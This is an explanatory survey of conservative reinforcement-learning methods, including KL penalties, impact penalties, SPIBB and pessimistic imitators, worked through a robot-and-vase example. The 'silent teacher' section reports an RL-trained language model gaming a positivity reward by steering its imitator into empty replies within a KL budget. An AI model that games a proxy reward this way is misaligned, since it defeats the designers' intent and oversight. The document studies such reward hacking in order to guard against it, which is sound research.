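Cohen and colleagues don't think replacing KL with just any other distance would help. Total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for any event, does worse. A limit of 0.05 would allow an outcome's probability to rise from zero to 5%, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the person, whereas KL would be infinite. Chi-squared would penalize the switch much more heavily than KL does, since a probability ratio of 2²⁰ could add about a million to the divergence instead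 of 14 nats. But it would still measure distance from the imitator, so it could not rule out everything the person would never do.

### The silent teacher

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a similar problem appears in practice. They used Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines. A separate program rewarded the teacher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

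With an ordinary KL penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a profitable strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the agent with a hard limit on its total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

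With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student usually did the same. Each empty exchange earned a reward of only 0.5 but used very few tokens, so many fitted into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript showed a pattern of empty replies, the original Mixtral model also predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used most of its budget to start the same pattern, with only moderate success.

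GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it favored the agent with the larger budget, counting the original model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

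Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If a policy always shows some behavior and its KL divergence from the original model is at most 10 nats, the original model must show that behavior in at least one in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the model that imitates humans.

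With the same total KL budget, silent replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20 nats, even though the average KL per token was lower.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small KL divergence. It does not test whether reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this particular reward. The resulting behavior, a teacher being rude, is also far from catastrophic.

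### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. Suppose three models put the chance of squeezing past the vase at 0, 1% and 3%, and the chance of going around it at 100%, 99% and 97%. The pessimistic imitator squeezes past with probability 0 and goes around with probability 97%. With the remaining 3% probability, it asks a person for help.

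If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. A limit on KL from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the person, and it rules out anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator has to keep models with very little weight to make sure that the correct model stays in the set. A parameter α determines how little. For the correct model to stay in the set with probability 1 − δ, α must be below δ times that model's initial weight. If the initial weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. The models in such a large set will often disagree, which leaves less probability for acting and more for asking for help. In an extreme case, the imitator gives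 every action a probability of zero, and the agent cannot act without help.

The requests become rarer over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite total, which still allows many requests. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, for example, that total would be finite, and the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

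Nobody has built a practical version. The exact method takes far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small set of language models as a substitute when a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might overlook the same possibility. They also accept that a policy that only does things its human demonstrators might do may miss some of what a superhuman system could achieve.

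## In what sense each method is conservative

Papers on several of these methods use the word "conservative". Turner and colleagues call their aim "conservative agency", meaning that the agent pursues its task reward while preserving its ability to pursue other rewards. Kumar and colleagues named their offline method Conservative Q-Learning. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) uses "conservative policy improvement" for methods such as SPIBB. For RLHF, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses "pessimism" for lowering a response's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it.

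If a single idea lies behind all of these, it is roughly this argument:

1. The reference policy is acceptable.
2. Harm grows as the agent departs from the reference.
3. The method limits how far the agent departs.

Together, these premises would imply that the agent cannot do much harm, but any of them can fail while the others hold, and which one is most likely to fail depends on the method. A single decision with made-up numbers can show this.

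### A robot with three options

A robot has to fetch a parcel. It can wait, take a careful route, or take a short route that breaks a vase. Breaking the vase lowers the true reward by 30 points but doesn't change the proxy reward. An earlier policy made this decision 100 times, and the records contain only proxy rewards.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward | Logged policy | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
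| Wait | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Careful route | 8 | 8 | 79% | 0.1 |
| Short route | 10 | −20 | 1% | 1 |

A robot that maximizes the proxy always takes the short route and earns −20. The logged policy earns 0.79 · 8 − 0.01 · 20 = 6.12 on average, and the best possible result is 8.

With an impact penalty of strength 5, the scores are 0 for waiting, 7.5 for the careful route and 5 for the short route, so the robot takes the careful route. It does the same at any strength between about 2.2 and 80. With a weaker penalty the robot takes the short route, and with a stronger one it waits.

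SPIBB with a threshold of 10 treats the short route as uncertain because the data contain only one example of it. It keeps the probability of the short route at 1% and assigns the other 99% to the careful route, which raises the true value to 7.72.

Under a KL penalty, each option's new probability is proportional to its logged probability times exp(proxy reward/β). With β = 1, the short route's probability rises from 1% to 8.6% and the true value falls to 5.60, below that of the starting policy. With β = 5, the short route's probability rises to 1.8% and the true value is 7.12.

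Raising β increases the true value to a peak of about 7.21, near β = 3.3, after which it falls back toward 6.12 as the robot copies the logged policy more closely. No value of β brings the probability of the short route below 1%, because a KL penalty never makes the option with the highest proxy reward less likely than it is under the reference.

This calculation applies to both behavior regularization and RLHF, because their formulas are the same for a single decision. In offline learning, the misleading 10 would typically be a poor estimate based on one record, while in RLHF it would be a mistake by the reward model.

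### Changing the circumstances

The table shows what the robot does when one fact about the situation changes.

| Change | Impact penalty, strength 5 | SPIBB, threshold 10 | KL penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful route | Short route 1% | Short route 8.6% |
| 100 times as many records | Careful route | Short route always | Short route 8.6% |
| Logged policy takes the short route 40% of the time | Careful route | Short route always | Short route 88% |
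| The vase falls if the robot waits | Short route | Short route 1% | Short route 8.6% |
| A new option, never logged, has an estimate of 12 | New option | Short route 1% | Short route 8.6% |

With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the data contain 100 examples of the short route. That is enough for SPIBB to class the route as well sampled, so its policy always takes it and earns a true reward of −20. The safety guarantee still holds, because the average proxy reward rises from 6.42 to 10. With this much data, SPIBB no longer limits departures from the reference policy. The KL penalty does not depend on the number of records, so its result stays the same.

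**A bad logged policy.** Suppose the earlier policy waited 20% of the time and split the rest equally between the two routes. It broke the vase 40% of the time and earned −4.8 on average. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the robot takes the short route 88% of the time, up from 40%, and even at β = 5 it does so 58% of the time. With 40 examples of the short route in the data, SPIBB always takes it. The impact penalty does not depend on the logged policy, so the robot still takes the careful route.

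*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about offline learning in general. Staying near the data does not imply safety, because nothing in the standard setting keeps unsafe states out of the data. The paper's method also uses a KL penalty toward a behavior policy, but it assumes that this policy stays within a set of safe states. The policy can be mediocre, as long as it is random enough to explore that set. This makes the first premise an explicit assumption, which someone has to make true by writing a safe controller or collecting only safe data.

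**Harmful waiting.** Suppose the robot is holding up a tilting shelf, and the vase on it will fall and break if the robot does nothing. Waiting now has a true reward of −30, but its impact score is still zero because waiting is the baseline. The short route also leaves the vase broken, so its impact score drops from 1 to about 0, and the robot takes that route.

Suppose the robot could also crawl under the sofa, which the logged policy never did. It would get stuck there and earn nothing, but a learned value estimate wrongly puts this option at 12. Getting stuck hardly changes the room, so the impact score is 0.1 and the penalized reward is 11.5, the highest of all the options. The impact penalty gives no protection here because the error is in the estimated task reward, and the penalty only measures changes to the room. The KL penalty rules the option out, because giving any probability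 to an action the logged policy never takes makes the KL divergence infinite. SPIBB also keeps the option's probability at zero.

In practice the reference is often a model fitted to the data. Lim and colleagues warn that such a model may assign some probability to things that are not in the data. If the model assigned crawling under the sofa a probability of 0.1%, a robot with β = 1 would crawl there about 6% of the time.

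### Whether harm grows with departure

The best policy, always taking the careful route, has a KL divergence of 0.236 nats from the original logged policy and earns 8. Another policy takes the short route 13.5% of the time and otherwise waits or takes the careful route in the same proportions as the logged policy. It has almost the same divergence, 0.235 nats, but earns only 2.8. We therefore can't tell the best policy from a harmful one by their distance from the reference, and the reference itself, at distance zero, earns less than the best policy.

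What does grow with distance is an upper limit on how much harm can increase. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives one. If a judge labels each response from 0 to 1 for harm, and the average KL divergence from the reference is at most κ, then

change in the average harm label ≤ √(κ/2)

At a divergence of 0.235 nats, the robot could break the vase at most 34 percentage points more often than the logged policy. The policy above breaks it 12.5 points more often. The limit is too loose for most purposes. It exceeds 100 percentage points when the divergence is above 2 nats, and lowering it to one percentage point would require a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats.

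The limit also applies only to the prompts used to measure the divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that a large change to a model's parameters can add very little KL if it barely affects responses to the training prompts. The paper therefore penalizes the size of the parameter change, a measure that does not depend on those prompts.

For impact penalties, this premise depends on the scores, and the example works because the careful route scores only 0.1. Suppose the robot has to move several chairs to take that route, which is harmless but raises its score to 0.9. The careful route then beats the short one only at penalty strengths above 20 and beats waiting only at strengths below about 8.9, so no strength selects it. With these rewards, a strength that selects the careful route exists only if the route's score is below 0.8. *Challenges for Using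 Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* adds that a penalty on all impact also discourages beneficial side effects, such as a chemical plant capturing carbon dioxide at no cost.

SPIBB does not need the premise in this form, because its theorem limits the loss of return directly.

### The worst case behind a KL penalty

There is an exact sense in which a KL penalty is pessimistic. Imagine an opponent who can lower the reward of each option by an amount Δ, or raise it by making Δ negative. The opponent must satisfy

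E_ref( exp(Δ/β) ) ≤ 1

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. The penalized reward then equals the worst result the opponent can cause:

E_π(r) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = min over allowed Δ of E_π(r − Δ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Therefore Σ π · ln( π_ref · exp(Δ/β) / π ) ≤ ln E_ref( exp(Δ/β) ) ≤ 0.
2. Rearranging gives Σ π · Δ ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref), so no allowed Δ costs the agent more than the KL penalty does.
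3. The choice Δ = β · ln(π/π_ref) costs exactly that much. It is allowed, because exp(Δ/β) is then π/π_ref, which averages to 1 under the reference.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this result and extends it to a wider family of divergences. In its notation, β is the inverse of the penalty strength. The paper credits Ortega and Lee (2014) with a version for single decisions. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) had also shown that regularized objectives can be rewritten as problems with an adversarial reward.

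The opponent has to offset reductions in reward with increases elsewhere. For the robot with β = 1, it lowers the short route by 2.15 and the careful route by 0.15, and raises waiting by 7.85, so all three options have a reward of 7.85. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that this equality holds among the options that the best KL-penalized policy uses. In their gridworld example, the agent earns 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water.

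The result also guarantees that the policy's true value is at least its penalized proxy value, provided the true reward is one that the opponent could have chosen. This guarantee fails for the robot, where the penalized value is 7.85 and the true value is 5.60, because the proxy overstates the short route by 30, not 2.15.

A stronger penalty doesn't fix this. With β = 5, the opponent lowers the short route by 2.84. However large β becomes, the reduction for the best penalized policy stays below 3.58, the difference between the short route's proxy reward of 10 and the logged policy's average of 6.42. The opponent cannot choose the true reward at any β, because the condition on Δ rules out a positive average reduction under the reference, and the proxy overstates the logged policy's average reward by 0.3. A KL penalty is therefore pessimistic about how other policies compare with the reference,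 but it doesn't guard against the proxy overstating the reference's own average reward.

The same proof gives a weaker guarantee for any error. If Δ is now the true overstatement, then

true value ≥ penalized proxy value − β · ln E_ref( exp(Δ/β) )

For the robot, the right-hand side is −17.5 with β = 1, −0.9 with β = 5 and 5.97 with β = 20. The bound is respectable at β = 20, but the robot then takes the careful route only 84% of the time and earns 6.52, not much more than the logged policy. A designer also cannot calculate the bound without knowing the errors. If the overstatement is heavy-tailed under the reference, in Kwa and colleagues' sense, the average of exp(Δ/β) is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

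A method can be robust to reward errors without using a trusted policy. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) starts from a set of possible rewards and derives the penalty that protects against the worst of them. If the rewards can be anywhere within a distance α of the proxy, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest when the agent chooses every action equally often. With α = 5, the robot would take the short route 65% of the time and the careful route 35%, and earn about −10. This hedges between two routes with similar proxy rewards, but the calculation does not account for the earlier policy, which almost never took the short route.

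### Arguments for a single idea

Buckman and colleagues make the most developed case for treating many of these methods as one. They start with any choice between options where the chooser sees scores instead of true values. Their bound on the resulting loss can be written as

shortfall ≤ ( best true value − highest score ) + largest overstatement

A single large overestimate can ruin the choice, but underestimating most options does no harm as long as one good option keeps a fair score. Without a penalty, the robot's highest score is 10 and its largest overestimate is 30, so the bound is 8 − 10 + 30 = 28. This equals the robot's actual shortfall, from 8 to −20.

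This supports pessimism whatever the source of the error. With an impact penalty of strength 30, the scores are 0, 5 and −20. None exceeds the true reward, and the bound falls to 3. Turner and colleagues similarly describe the penalty strength as roughly expressing the designer's beliefs about how wrong the reward function might be.

Buckman and colleagues apply the bound to learning from fixed data and distinguish two families of methods. "Uncertainty-aware" methods subtract more where the data are scarcer, while "proximal" methods subtract more the further a policy departs from the one that generated the data. They prove that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats every departure as maximally uncertain. They place BEAR, BRAC, CQL and SPIBB in the proximal family, along with a 2019 method by Jaques and colleagues that uses a KL penalty to train dialogue systems from recorded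 conversations. That method connects offline learning directly to the penalty now common in RLHF.

SPIBB fits the proximal family poorly because its restriction disappears as data accumulates. Buckman and colleagues also cite it as similar to the uncertainty-aware methods, and that description seems closer to how it works.

A different link concerns penalties on the policy and on value estimates, which look like separate techniques. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two can produce the same policy. In their construction, lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions makes the critic learn

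Q_b(s, a) · π_b(a|s) / π(a|s)

where Q_b is the value of an action if the agent follows the behavior policy π_b afterwards. The actor maximizes the logarithm of this expression, which is ln Q_b + ln π_b − ln π. On average, the last two terms are minus the KL divergence from the behavior policy. A method that never mentions KL has therefore imposed a KL penalty.

The proof requires a specific penalty strength, a finite number of states and actions, positive rewards and an unusual loss function for the critic. Eysenbach and colleagues say that practical versions of the methods do not always behave alike, although the results of their experiments with common settings largely matched the theory.

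Impact penalties are less closely related to the other methods. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives two interpretations of their strength. It can express how far the designer is willing to move from prior knowledge, or it can be the weight at which the penalty is equivalent to a hard limit on impact. Both interpretations also apply to β in RLHF, but they apply to almost any penalty, so they are weak evidence that the methods share an idea about safety.

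### Arguments for keeping them apart

Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance of offline learning to their work on reward hacking "superficial", because the two have different sources of error. They list impact penalties and quantilizers as alternatives to their approach. They leave open whether offline algorithms could also prevent reward hacking.

Buckman and colleagues criticize proximal methods because the penalty remains even when the data describe the environment perfectly, so the agent may never find the best policy. In their experiments on an 8 × 8 grid, an uncertainty-aware method approached the best policy as the dataset grew, but a proximal method did not. They conclude that research should not focus on proximal methods, which they expect to become obsolete as ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty improve.

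Suppose the robot subtracts 10/√N from the proxy reward of an option with N records. With 100 records in total, the careful route scores 6.9 and the short route 0, so the robot makes the best choice. With 10,000, the scores are 7.9 and 9, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase every time. The uncertainty has shrunk, but the proxy still leaves out the vase. The KL penalty does not shrink with more data, which is a defect if the reward is right and a safeguard if it is wrong. A designer who treated both limited data and a wrong reward as "uncertainty" could easily remove this safeguard while trying to fix a defect.

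Turner and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from safe reinforcement learning, which mostly tries to prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training. They argue that if the objective is wrong, an agent can train safely and still learn an arbitrarily bad policy. They also do not assume that designers can list a reasonable set of possible reward functions and prepare for the worst one, since an impact penalty is meant for designers who cannot say how their reward might be wrong.

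Even within RLHF, Hahami and colleagues separate staying near the reference from doubting the reward. They replace the single reward with a range of plausible rewards and use

effective reward = −β · ln E( exp(−r/β) )

where the average E is over the plausible rewards r for a response. A large β gives nearly the average reward and a small one gives nearly the lowest. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty for simplicity, but they say that the two play distinct roles and need not be equal.

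Suppose ten reward models score the robot's short route, and nine give it 10 while one gives it −20. The average is 7, but with β = 5 the effective reward is −8.6. With the usual KL penalty added, also at β = 5, the robot takes the short route 0.04% of the time and earns 7.60. The KL penalty alone could not reduce the short route's probability below 1%. If all ten models wrongly gave the route 10, the effective reward would stay at 10 and the pessimism would have no effect. A standard reward model outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so a developer who wants this kind of pessimism has to build it separately.

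More pessimism can also give worse results. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to do well under the worst plausible reward. Its gold reward peaked at only 0.79, well below both ordinary PPO and their own method, which minimizes worst-case regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward. They explain that a method focused on worst-case value can ignore how the proxy ranks responses, while minimizing regret uses that ranking. Neither the worst-case method nor the regret method needs a reference policy to decide what to be pessimistic about.

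The methods share a mathematical form and a reason to distrust high scores, but not a standard of acceptable behavior. Because they guard against different errors, a designer can combine them. With an impact penalty of strength 5 and a KL penalty with β = 1, the robot in the original example takes the short route 0.1% of the time, never crawls under the sofa, and earns 7.97. But if the vase falls when the robot waits, and the logged policy already takes the short route 40% of the time, the robot takes the short route 92% of the time under the same penalties.
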